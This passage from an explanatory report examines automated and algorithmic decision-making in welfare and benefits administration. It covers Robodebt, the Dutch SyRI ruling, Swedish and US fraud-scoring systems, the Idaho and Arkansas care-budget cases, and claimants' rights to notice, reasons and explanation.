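The other possible reading is that an unlawful rule does damage no matter who applies it. The court's declaration supports this reading, since it would apply equally to a debt a caseworker had calculated by hand. Australian law already allowed a computer to make social security decisions, so using one did not make the debts invalid.

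Automation still greatly increased the scale of the harm. The Australian Academy of the Humanities notes that people following the same procedure could have made the same miscalculations, but more slowly and perhaps with more room for challenge. At 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. The tribunal rulings and court cases would probably have ended the practice long before then.

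The income-averaging rule therefore caused the false debts, and automation is the main reason there were so many. A human reviewer would have prevented the harm only if they had been free to reject averaging and had enough time to ask employers when the income was earned. The government had cut that work to save money.

### The recommended law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear route to review, and that departments should explain the process in plain language on their websites and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions,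 including their fairness and ease of use.

Publishing the rules could have helped in 2015, because an outside expert would have needed only a few minutes to spot the problem with dividing a year's income by 26. But by early 2017 critics had explained the error in public, and the government carried on anyway. The proposed auditor would need the power to obtain legal advice and other internal documents, or officials could mislead it as they had misled the Ombudsman.

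The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. The Royal Commission had asked the government only to consider a new law on automation, so accepting the recommendations did not commit it to passing one. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. According to The Medical Republic, Kate Chaney told Parliament in September 2026 that the government had still not implemented the two recommendations on automation. Her private member's bill would implement them.

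Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, criticised averaging while Robodebt was running. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms so far protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such failures.

Australia has since had further trouble with automated decisions. In November 2024 the employment department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman about potentially unlawful cancellations of job seekers' income support, according to the Ombudsman's report *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Software had also automatically cancelled payments to 45 job seekers. The report's subtitle, "when the law is changed but the system isn't", would also describe VA's burial claims.

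In aged care, an automated tool made the final decisions on older people's support packages for most of a year. Chaney said that staff could not override a result even when they believed it was wrong, and that some people had lost support while their condition worsened. Patricia Sparrow, head of the older people's organisation COTA Australia, wants anyone affected by an automated decision to have access to a person with the authority to change it.

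## Why did a Dutch court stop the SyRI fraud-detection system?

In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system"), chiefly because the government kept the risk model secret and nobody outside could tell whether it selected people for good reasons. The court did this even though SyRI only selected people in the Netherlands for investigation, and analysts checked the selections before investigators received them. A flag alone could not take away anyone's benefit, whereas Robodebt turned a mismatch between two records into a debt.

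According to the government, SyRI compared existing records using a simple decision tree, so it was not a modern AI system. People often confuse SyRI with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a separate case in which the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded their benefits back.

### How SyRI picked people

From January 2014, Dutch law let two or more public bodies ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI for a joint project. Municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could take part. So could the Employee Insurance Agency (UWV), which pays unemployment and disability benefits, and the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), which pays state old-age and survivors' pensions. The police and prosecutors could not start a project but could ask for its results.

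The judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), sets out how a project ran:

1. The participating bodies sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities.
2. The foundation combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes. It kept the key separately.
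3. Software compared the coded records with a risk model. Each indicator in the model carried points, and a total below a fixed cut-off produced no flag.
4. The foundation decoded the flagged records and passed them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which were worth investigating.
5. The minister sent risk reports on the people who remained to the bodies that had requested the project.

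A body that received a report could do desk research, visit the person's home or hold a hearing to prepare sanctions, according to Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020).

Marijke Bos, an invented widow, draws a survivor's pension that would end if she moved in with a new partner. She still gets a healthcare allowance at the rate for couples because the tax administration has not yet processed her husband's death. The government gave a similar example of a warning sign, in which someone draws social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance as part of a couple. Marijke's coded record would make it look as if she were hiding a partner.

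The model gave more points to rarer indicators, so unusual records tended to score higher. A recent widow's records may be unusual for reasons unrelated to fraud. An analyst who compared the dates could see the explanation and drop her case. Otherwise the SVB could receive a report about her, which the minister could keep for up to two years. Nobody had to tell her, so she would find out only if she asked to see the register of reports or an investigator contacted her.

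The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including pensions, benefits, taxes, property, debts, education and housing. The judges found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that did not qualify.

### Few projects and no proven results

Between 2008 and 2014, officials used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 of 160 joint anti-fraud projects. After the law took effect, public bodies launched five more but carried out only two and cancelled the rest, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that Rotterdam's mayor stopped one in 2019 because "it went too far".

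Investigators found nothing wrong in 62 of 113 files from Capelle aan den IJssel, a town next to Rotterdam. This figure is widely repeated, but SyRI did not select those files. Agencies had chosen them in a separate exercise, as Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, explained in written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2018). SyRI had produced 137 reports on people in Capelle, which led to a list of 41 addresses. Van Ark also admitted that the foundation had destroyed the coded files from Capelle and Eindhoven almost a year and a half late.

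It took longer to learn what happened at the 41 addresses. A year later, Van Ark wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2019) that the SyRI reports had played no role in the Capelle investigations because some data fields contained the wrong entries. She confirmed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2020) that, as far as she could trace, none of the reports had led to an investigation. A draft evaluation had already stated this and, according to the MP who questioned her, explained that the reports mostly contained information that was out of date or that agencies already had. The final version omitted the finding, and Van Ark could not establish why.

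The law required agencies to report the outcome of each flag so that the minister could improve the model. Nobody investigated the flags in Capelle, so they cannot be used to estimate SyRI's accuracy.

### The fair-balance test

Several civil liberties groups, including Privacy First and the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the state, and the trade union confederation FNV joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with this right only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing. The judges had to decide whether the SyRI legislation struck a fair balance between the public interest in fighting fraud and the intrusion into people's lives.

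The judges agreed with the government that fraud was a serious problem, citing undisputed figures that included €153 million in social security fraud. They also agreed that the state should use new technology against it, and they rejected the claim that the government had to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

The legislation failed because nobody could verify how SyRI affected people. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection, so the court could not check the claim that SyRI was only a simple decision tree or see how the inspectorate had validated it. The court accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law allowed it. Someone like Marijke could hardly defend herself against a report without knowing what had prompted it. People the model had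 cleared could not find out whether the agencies had been right to use their data.

Secrecy also made it impossible for the court to rule out discrimination. Agencies had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants argued that officials who search mainly in such places will find more irregularities there, which then seems to justify searching there again. The judges did not consider the choice of districts unlawful in itself. But because SyRI used so much data, they saw a risk that the model would link suspicion to low socio-economic status or an immigrant background, and they could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

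SyRI also lacked an independent check before a project began. Each agency judged only whether its own data were necessary, and nobody outside assessed the effect of combining all the files. The steering group that advised the minister was made up of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the absence of other legal safeguards to make up for it. This wording suggests that a court might accept a confidential model if an independent auditor could examine it and its results.

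#### Why the analysts' check was not enough

The government pointed out that analysts checked for wrong flags before anyone received a report. The court considered this insufficient because the public did not know how the analysts made the final selection, and the people concerned did not learn how it worked or what the result was in their own case. Analysts may have rejected most of the flags or almost none. The court also could not tell whether the analysts were independent enough, since other parts of the labour inspectorate could take part in the same project.

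Van Ark had told parliament that a SyRI report was not proof, that it could never be the sole ground for a sanction, and that a person could appeal any sanction. The court still found that a report had a significant effect on a person's private life. It did not decide whether issuing a report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

#### What remained lawful

The court declared that the SyRI rules had no binding effect, but it left in place agencies' general power to share data. It did not prohibit risk profiles, and it distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which Dutch judges had accepted profiles that used limited data and objective criteria. It refused to order the government to publish the models from two projects, partly because the claimants could seek this through a different court procedure.

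The government did not appeal. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), Van Ark said this was partly because SyRI had not proved effective. She wanted to develop a replacement with better safeguards, and insisted that other risk-based checks should continue. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) rejects risk profiling altogether as inherently discriminatory.

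### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a pension agency pays 10,000 people, and 200 of them have irregular claims. Its model flags 60% of those 200 and 5% of everyone else.

| | Irregularity | No irregularity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

*share of flags that are right = 120 ÷ 610 ≈ 20%*

The model wrongly flags only one in 20 people with valid claims, but four out of five of its flags are wrong because irregularities are rare. People with valid claims outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so even the small share who are wrongly flagged outnumber the people who are correctly flagged.

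A caseworker who opens one of the 610 files should therefore expect to find nothing wrong, and should look as hard for an innocent explanation as for evidence of fraud. In Marijke's case, the caseworker should ask the tax administration when it learned of her husband's death. The caseworker needs to see which records disagree, because a score alone doesn't show where to look. Closing a file must also be as easy as pursuing it. If caseworkers have to justify every closed file to a supervisor but can send a demand with one click, the agency will send too many demands.

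Caseworkers also have to be very accurate. Suppose they recognise 90% of the real irregularities but wrongly confirm 10% of the mistaken flags. Of their 157 adverse findings, 49, or nearly a third, would be wrong. To bring that share down to about 4%, they would have to confirm only 1% of the mistaken flags, but automation bias would lead them to confirm more.

With a stricter cut-off, a larger share of the flags would be correct, but the model would miss more irregular claims. If it flagged 40% of the irregular claims and 2% of the others, there would be 276 flags, of which 29% would be correct, and 120 irregular claims would go unnoticed instead of 80.

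#### The argument for checking by risk

The same numbers are also a good argument for risk scoring. If the agency chose 610 people at random, it would expect to find only about 12 irregularities. To find 120, it would have to check 6,000 people and bother 5,880 who had done nothing wrong, compared with 490 under the model. UWV defends its own methods this way, arguing that concentrating on the 5% of clients with a higher risk of breaking the rules spares the other 95% unnecessary questions.

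Agencies also have a duty to protect public money. *Uppdrag att kraftsamla mot organiserad brottslighet i välfärden*, a report by Sweden's Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan), warns that benefit crime and wrong payments erode trust in the authorities and the whole welfare system. A risk score can direct scarce investigators to the cases where they are most likely to find something.

This defence covers only how many innocent people an agency investigates, not who they are. If the same kinds of people appear among the 490 every year, they bear most of the burden of protecting everyone's money. An investigation is unpleasant even for people who are cleared. In Denmark, the authorities use an algorithm to predict relationship status in pension and childcare schemes, and one person there told Amnesty International that being investigated was like "sitting at the end of the gun".

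### Sweden: parents of sick children

Unlike SyRI, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's system used a machine-learning model, and much more is known about whom it picked. From 2013 it scored applicants for benefits, including parents who take time off work to care for a sick child. A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation.

Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* spent three years asking the agency for information. The agency refused almost every request, including one for figures it had already published. The journalists obtained data from the agency's supervisory body, the ISF, which had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally.

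The data covered 6,129 investigations of parents from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The random group is what makes the data so useful, because it shows how often people make mistakes whether or not a model suspects them. Lighthouse Reports found large differences:

| Group | Likelihood of selection by the model | Likelihood of a wrong flag for people with no mistakes |
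|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | More than 1.5 times | More than 1.7 times |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish background | Almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| No university degree, compared with a degree | More than 3.3 times | More than 3 times |
| Income below the median, compared with above | Almost 3 times | More than 3 times |

The agency questioned whether the ISF's tests were an accepted way to measure equal treatment, and the result does depend on the test. Flags against people with foreign backgrounds were 1.2 times as likely to be correct as flags against people with Swedish backgrounds. By that measure, the model did not flag people with foreign backgrounds too readily, even though those who had made no mistake were far more likely to be investigated than people with Swedish backgrounds who had made no mistake. These results can both hold if the groups make mistakes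 at different rates. But the model flagged people with foreign backgrounds more often than their share of mistakes in the random sample would justify. The first measure does not support the model's treatment of women either, because flags against women were slightly less likely to be correct than flags against men, and women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample.

The agency had designed its own fairness test, which the model would have passed for all the groups in the table. According to Lighthouse Reports, the test's limits were so loose that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass.

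The agency also estimated fraud without investigating whether errors were intentional. In its random sample, 20.2% of applications included at least one day that it should not have paid for, and it counted every application with two or more such days as intentional. If the threshold had been four days, the share of faulty applications classed as fraud would have fallen from nearly a quarter to just over 6%. In 2022 its investigators examined 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The next year prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

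Anders Viseth, who oversaw the algorithm, argued that being investigated did not disadvantage people because a human investigator always made the final decision. The agency also said that people entitled to a benefit would receive it even if the model flagged them. But the agency delayed payments during investigations, and some parents had no money for basic needs.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, citing the journalists' work in its *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). The agency using the model withdrew it that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) records that the authority closed the case in November because the agency had no plans to bring the model back. IMY did not rule on the model's legality, so the inquiry produced no Swedish equivalent of the SyRI judgment.

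The agency told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*) that it had suspended the model so it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law. It also said that employers now send it absence data, which it expects to be fairly accurate. An employer's record of whether a parent was at work on the day claimed is direct evidence about the claim, unlike a score based on what similar people did in the past.

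### The Netherlands: tracking where people log in

UWV reviewed its own fraud systems after the SyRI judgment, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*. But it later had to stop one of its risk scans, which looked for people who received unemployment benefit while staying abroad without permission. DutchNews.nl's *Benefits agency UWV breached privacy rules with IP monitoring* (2023) reported that UWV placed cookies on the computers of everyone who logged in to its website and used their IP addresses to work out where they were, even if there was no sign of fraud.

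UWV stopped the scan in February 2023. The minister told the Tweede Kamer that it had broken data protection and telecommunications law. Outside lawyers had advised that an agency could in principle use IP addresses as a risk indicator, but could not collect them through cookies for this purpose, and that using them routinely was disproportionate. Careful investigation by a caseworker could not fix this, because the agency had no right to the data that led to the investigation.

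An internal UWV note acknowledged that stopping the scan made people with open cases wait even longer for a decision. According to a ministry note on berthub.eu, UWV initially planned to reopen finished cases only on request, and later considered reviewing all of them. It saw the possibly unlawful use of IP addresses as a reason to reverse decisions, but it also believed it had proved that the people concerned were abroad. Reopening cases only on request helps few people if they do not know how UWV came to suspect them. By the time of the note, UWV had received three requests.

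UWV had two other scans, one for people who might have lost their jobs through their own fault and one for people whose job searches might be ineffective. According to the Tweede Kamer, when the job-search scan flags someone, an adviser first judges whether there is reason to talk to them, and UWV can then offer extra support. A wrong flag from this scan harms a person much less than a fraud investigation does.

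### The United States: screening veterans' medical forms

VA has a strong reason to look for fraud because it paid more than $195 billion to over 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Drops 10-Year AI Claims Review Plan After Veteran Backlash* reported that in March 2026, after protests from veterans' groups, VA dropped a plan to scan 1.2 million finished disability claims for signs of fraud. If that scan had wrongly flagged 5% of honest claims, as in the pension example, it would have cast suspicion on nearly 59,000 veterans.

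VA kept the tool for new Disability Benefits Questionnaires, the forms on which doctors describe a veteran's condition. Officials said the tool would look for suspicious patterns but would not reopen finished claims or automatically cut benefits, according to OKdiario's *The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) was set to reopen a million* (2026). The stated targets include "claims sharks", businesses that exploit veterans who need help with a claim.

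A critic in Small Wars Journal described the tool as AI that treats veterans with suspicion. VA denies that it screens claims with AI. They may be using the term differently, since software can find identical passages in thousands of forms without a trained model. A flag affects the veteran the same way whether or not the software counts as AI.

MyMilitaryBenefits reports that the tool looks for "boilerplate" wording. If a doctor examined 300 veterans with bad knees and described each in the same stock phrases, the software might flag all 300 forms, even though the repetition shows only how the doctor writes. A caseworker would have to check each veteran's treatment records or order a new examination to find out whether the knee is as bad as the doctor described.

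## What notice, reasons and hearing is a claimant owed?

When VA's fraud software flags a veteran's medical form, the veteran can respond to the suspicion only if VA tells him about it. The US Constitution entitles people to notice and a chance to respond when the state takes away a benefit they already receive, though the full hearing may come only afterwards. EU law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Neither clearly requires an agency to tell claimants that software summarised or ranked their files.

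### When the hearing has to come first

In the late 1960s, New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice by letter before it stopped their payments. They could discuss the letter with a caseworker, but they could not appear before the official who made the final decision or question witnesses against them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court found this unconstitutional and required a hearing before payments stopped. The city had to let recipients speak for themselves, because a written statement or a caseworker's account was not enough.

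The hearing has to include:

- timely notice with detailed reasons
- a chance to give evidence in person and confront opposing witnesses
- a lawyer, if the recipient hires one
- an impartial decision-maker
- a decision based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing
- a statement of the reasons and evidence behind the decision

An official who privately relied on a risk score would break the rule about evidence, since the recipient could not have answered it.

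Six years later the Court declined to extend this to disability insurance. The claimant, Eldridge, had received benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him explaining why it thought he had recovered. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back. SSA stopped his benefits anyway, and he could get a hearing only afterward.

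The US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) upheld this procedure. It set out three factors for deciding how much process the Constitution requires:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

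On the first factor, the majority reasoned that disability insurance does not depend on financial need, so losing it would usually do less damage than losing welfare. On the second, it thought doctors' reports made disability decisions easier to handle on paper. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the assumption of limited hardship speculative. The Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the whole family slept in one bed.

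The lawyers also disagreed about how often SSA made mistakes. Hearings reversed 58.6% of the reconsideration decisions that people appealed, but only 3.3% of all decisions. The Court gave neither figure much weight, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first caseworker had misread the file.

Software weakens one part of this reasoning. The Court accepted a paper procedure partly because SSA told claimants its reasons, summarised the main evidence and gave their representatives access to everything it had relied on. If a caseworker now reads a software-generated summary of the medical records, a claimant who receives the records but not the summary cannot see what shaped the decision.

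Congress has since softened the result of *Mathews* by letting people whose disability benefits SSA stops on medical grounds keep being paid until a judge decides, if they ask within ten days of receiving the notice. If they lose, they may have to repay the money. New applicants have no payments to continue, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether they have the same constitutional protection as people already receiving benefits. Joan Petrak's rights to reasons and a hearing on her first claim therefore come mainly from the Social Security Act and SSA's own rules.

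### What is a human check worth?

The *Mathews* factors can be applied to human review of software. Suppose software screens beneficiaries and proposes to stop benefits for 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 (2%) still qualify. Having a caseworker check every case before benefits stop would cost $50 per case and catch half the mistakes.

*cost of the checks = 100,000 × $50 = $5 million*

*cost per error prevented = $5 million ÷ 1,000 = $5,000*

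The average disability insurance payment in 2026 is about $1,630 a month, or $19,600 a year. If a wrongly refused person would otherwise go a year without payments, checking the refusal looks like good value.

Caseworkers have to catch about 13% of the software's mistakes to keep the cost per error prevented below $19,600. If they approve nearly everything the software proposes, the agency spends the same $5 million but prevents few errors. Checking every case is also harder to justify when the software is more accurate. With an error rate of 0.2%, the same check would cost $50,000 per error prevented, and the agency might do better to check only the doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest.

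This arithmetic leaves out a large cost to the government. If the check delayed every decision by two weeks and benefits continued in the meantime, the agency would pay about $74 million to the 98,000 people who no longer qualified, almost 15 times the cost of the caseworkers. The agency could avoid most of this by checking cases during the notice period, before payments are due to stop. Some caseworkers would also make the opposite mistake and continue benefits that should end.

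However, a year's payments are a poor measure of the harm from a wrongful denial. Someone who wins an appeal gets back pay, but that does not return a repossessed house. Someone who never appeals may lose the benefit for many years. The calculation also treats a dollar as equally valuable to the agency and to a person with no other income, and it does not account for who is among the 2,000. If most of them have a mental illness that makes letters hard to deal with, the agency has more reason to pay for the check. The US Supreme Court has said that cost alone should not decide the matter.

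### Idaho: a budget nobody could explain

Idaho used a formula to determine how much care it would fund for adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community instead of in an institution. About 3,600 people were in the programme, which was part of Medicaid. After the state cut some of their budgets in 2011, several of them sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

An assessor visited each person, spoke to a guardian or relative and filled in a six-page form about the person's needs. For help with using the toilet, for example, the choices ranged from "independent" to "total support". The assessor then typed the answers into software that calculated a budget in dollars. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the software started one woman's budget at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added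 $8,881.87 because of where she lived. After further adjustments, it set the final amount and automatically exported the data into a notice.

The state withheld information that people needed to challenge the result. It first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the claimants. The notices did not explain individual cuts either. A judge found in 2014 that they gave only a general list of factors that might have affected a budget, in a ruling quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. A federal appeals court agreed in 2015, requiring reasons in "sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense", as quoted by Courthouse News Service.

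The state also kept a scoring booklet out of appeal hearings. Assessors used it to rate dozens of abilities, such as copying a circle or asking for food, then added up the points by hand and copied them onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but not copy it, because the publisher held the copyright and feared that people would learn the "right" answers. The judge held that the risk of error outweighed these concerns. A protective order could limit who saw the booklet, and participants would usually need only the scoring pages and worksheets.

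Once the claimants' lawyers could examine the formula, its weaknesses became clear. The state had started with 3,512 records of past participants, but its statistical software could use only 733. Many of the others had missing or absurd entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. State officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, but they had never checked how many budgets were actually insufficient. They also had not recalculated the formula every year, although they knew they should.

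Until the state abolished the process, Idaho let people ask for a human reconsideration of their budget, and staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. That rate can't be generalized to all budgets, because people with inadequate budgets were presumably more likely to ask, but it shows that reviewers with the power to change a budget often did so.

In March 2016 the judge found that the unreliable formula arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in breach of due process. He gave the state 90 days to produce four plans:

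1. Let participants see the parts of the booklet they need and use them on appeal.
2. Make sure that everyone has a suitable representative before the state confirms a cut.
3. Define the "health and safety" standard for a higher budget and say what evidence meets it.
4. Improve the formula and test it regularly.

He also rejected the state's third attempt at a notice, which had a box for assessors to tick if they had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. An assessor who relied entirely on someone else's comment could tick that box without explaining anything, leaving the participant with no idea what to dispute. A letter that gives "review of your medical records" as the basis for a refusal has the same fault if the caseworker read only a summary of them.

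The parties settled later in 2016. Participants can now copy their assessment materials, including the scoring book, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. Replacing the formula has been much harder. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work, and in November 2025 the ACLU of Idaho said the state still had no fair new system.

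### Arkansas: the nurse stays, the discretion goes

Arkansas made a similar change in January 2016. For about 17 years, nurses had assessed disabled Medicaid recipients and used their own judgement to set the weekly hours of home care, commonly up to 56. A nurse still did the assessment under the new system, but an algorithm used the answers to place the person in a tier with a fixed number of hours.

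Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had his Medicaid hours cut from 56 to 32. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had hers cut from 46 to 35, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports. The average cut among the people who sued in state court was 43%, according to Justia's case summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. They described going without food, lying in soiled clothes and missing treatments, according to the legal database Midpage.

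Two courts ruled against the state, for different reasons. The federal case concerned what the state had told individuals. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), a statement by the claimants' lawyers, reports that the judge found the state had given inadequate notice of the change in how it set hours. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas granted Jacobs a permanent injunction over the notice and dismissed her claims about hearings, but left her free to bring them again.

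The state case, *Ledgerwood*, concerned the government's failure to mention the new method of assessment in its public notice before adopting the rule. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary restraining order in 2017, and in May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm, which by then covered about 8,000 people, until it had properly adopted rules for it, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The state obtained approval for an emergency rule the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The trial judge held the state in contempt for this, but the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the finding, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

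The courts based these final rulings on notice and did not establish how many hours of care anyone needed, so a state could still apply a harsh formula after announcing it properly. Even so, public notice has some value because it gives nurses and families a chance to point out mistakes before the cuts begin.

#### Why the nurse and the assessor could not fix it

In both states, a trained person met the claimant and supplied most of the information. That person could correct an input but could not change the result. If an Arkansas nurse recorded everything accurately and Ledgerwood's tier still gave too few hours, the nurse could not add more. An Idaho assessor could record that someone needed "total support" but could not change the amount the formula allotted for it.

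Officials at later stages had little more power. Idaho's care managers had to keep each care plan within the budget. Hearing officers could send a case back but could not raise the budget. Two programme managers could raise it, but only for "reasons of health and safety". No law or regulation defined that phrase, and the managers did not explain their refusals.

Claimants in Arkansas wanted the state to give nurses back their discretion. Federal Medicaid officials said they would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Their concern was reasonable, since two nurses might give the same person different hours of care. A fixed formula avoids this but can give too few hours to everyone with an unusual condition. A state could keep the formula and let nurses depart from it with written reasons, which an auditor could compare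 across nurses.

### Reasons and explanations in Europe

European administrative law generally requires an authority to explain a decision against someone. Section 35 of Germany's Social Code Book X, for instance, requires a written decision to set out the main facts and legal grounds. An authority may leave out the reasons when it issues a decision with automatic equipment and the circumstances of the case do not call for them, but the recipient can then demand them within a year. Someone whose pension looks right may not mind the omission, but a person who does not suspect an error is unlikely to ask for reasons.

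The GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

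The court held that the firm had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The firm also claimed trade secrecy, but the judges held that a company cannot refuse access on that ground alone. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically bar access whenever a trade secret is involved. Idaho's judge reached a similar compromise over the scoring booklet, but he let participants use the pages themselves, which is more helpful for finding arithmetic mistakes.

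If a pension agency had to give Joan such an explanation, it might tell her that a model scored her claim low because her file had no specialist's report, and that one report would have put her above the threshold. She could act on that, but it would not be a lawful reason for refusing her, because the disability test depends on what she can do, and a missing report does not establish that. An agency therefore owes her both an explanation of the score and a reason based on the law and the facts of her case. VA's automated letters to survivors would not have provided such a reason, because they listed general conditions instead of findings.

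The right has the same limits as Article 22, so it covers a score like the one in the SCHUFA case but perhaps not a summary that a caseworker read before deciding. The EU's AI Act includes a separate right to an explanation.

### Must the agency say that it used AI?

Neither *Goldberg* nor *Mathews* requires an agency to name the tools it uses. The GDPR requires an agency to disclose solely automated decisions, but that duty does not apply if a caseworker genuinely makes the decision. Joan could still request a copy of her personal data, which should include a digest of her medical records, but she would have to know enough to ask.

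A sentence such as "we may use AI to process your claim" would hardly help her. Almost every claim passes through some software, so an agency could print it on every letter, and people would learn to skip it. A more useful notice would say what the software did and what the caseworker read:

*Software prepared a summary of your 1,000 pages of medical records. The caseworker read the summary and 60 of the pages.*

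With this, Joan's representative would know to check whether the physiotherapist's note on page 640 was among the 60. The agency would have to record which pages its staff opened, and caseworkers might reasonably dislike being watched so closely. The agency could instead ask them to list the pages they relied on.

When an agency uses software to rank claims, it doesn't need to make findings of fact to justify a claimant's place in the queue. But it should tell claimants that a faster route exists, that software chooses who gets it, and how to ask for a person to reconsider. The agency can do this without publishing the exact features that raise a score, which some applicants might imitate.

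#### Does the summary belong in the appeal record?

An agency might argue that the medical records are the evidence and that a digest is only a working note, like those a caseworker writes. Including the digest could even do harm if a judge also relied on it and repeated the caseworker's mistake.

But without the digest, the claimant may be unable to prove that it omitted something. If Joan's digest left out the note on page 640, the complete medical file would show only that the note existed, and everyone would assume that the caseworker had read it. The Idaho scoring booklet also came between the evidence and the result, and the judge saw that nobody could prove an error in the booklet without producing it at the hearing.

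The digest matters more in court than at a fresh hearing. At the hearing, the judge decides whether Joan is disabled and need not find out what the first caseworker overlooked, but a US court must accept SSA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. An agency could keep the digest in the record but apart from the evidence, labeled as software-generated, with the date, the version and links to the pages it drew on. VA already puts its evidence summary in the veteran's folder.

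### What algorithm registers tell people

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, so that people can find out about a system before it affects them. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested how much one of these registers revealed about Avola, a rules-based system that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The register belongs to an unnamed Dutch city and describes 18 systems in use.

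They worked with eight people: four city employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office and two staff from civil society organisations. Six of them marked up a map of Avola and the bodies that oversee it in workshops, adding what was missing and writing questions where the register left gaps.

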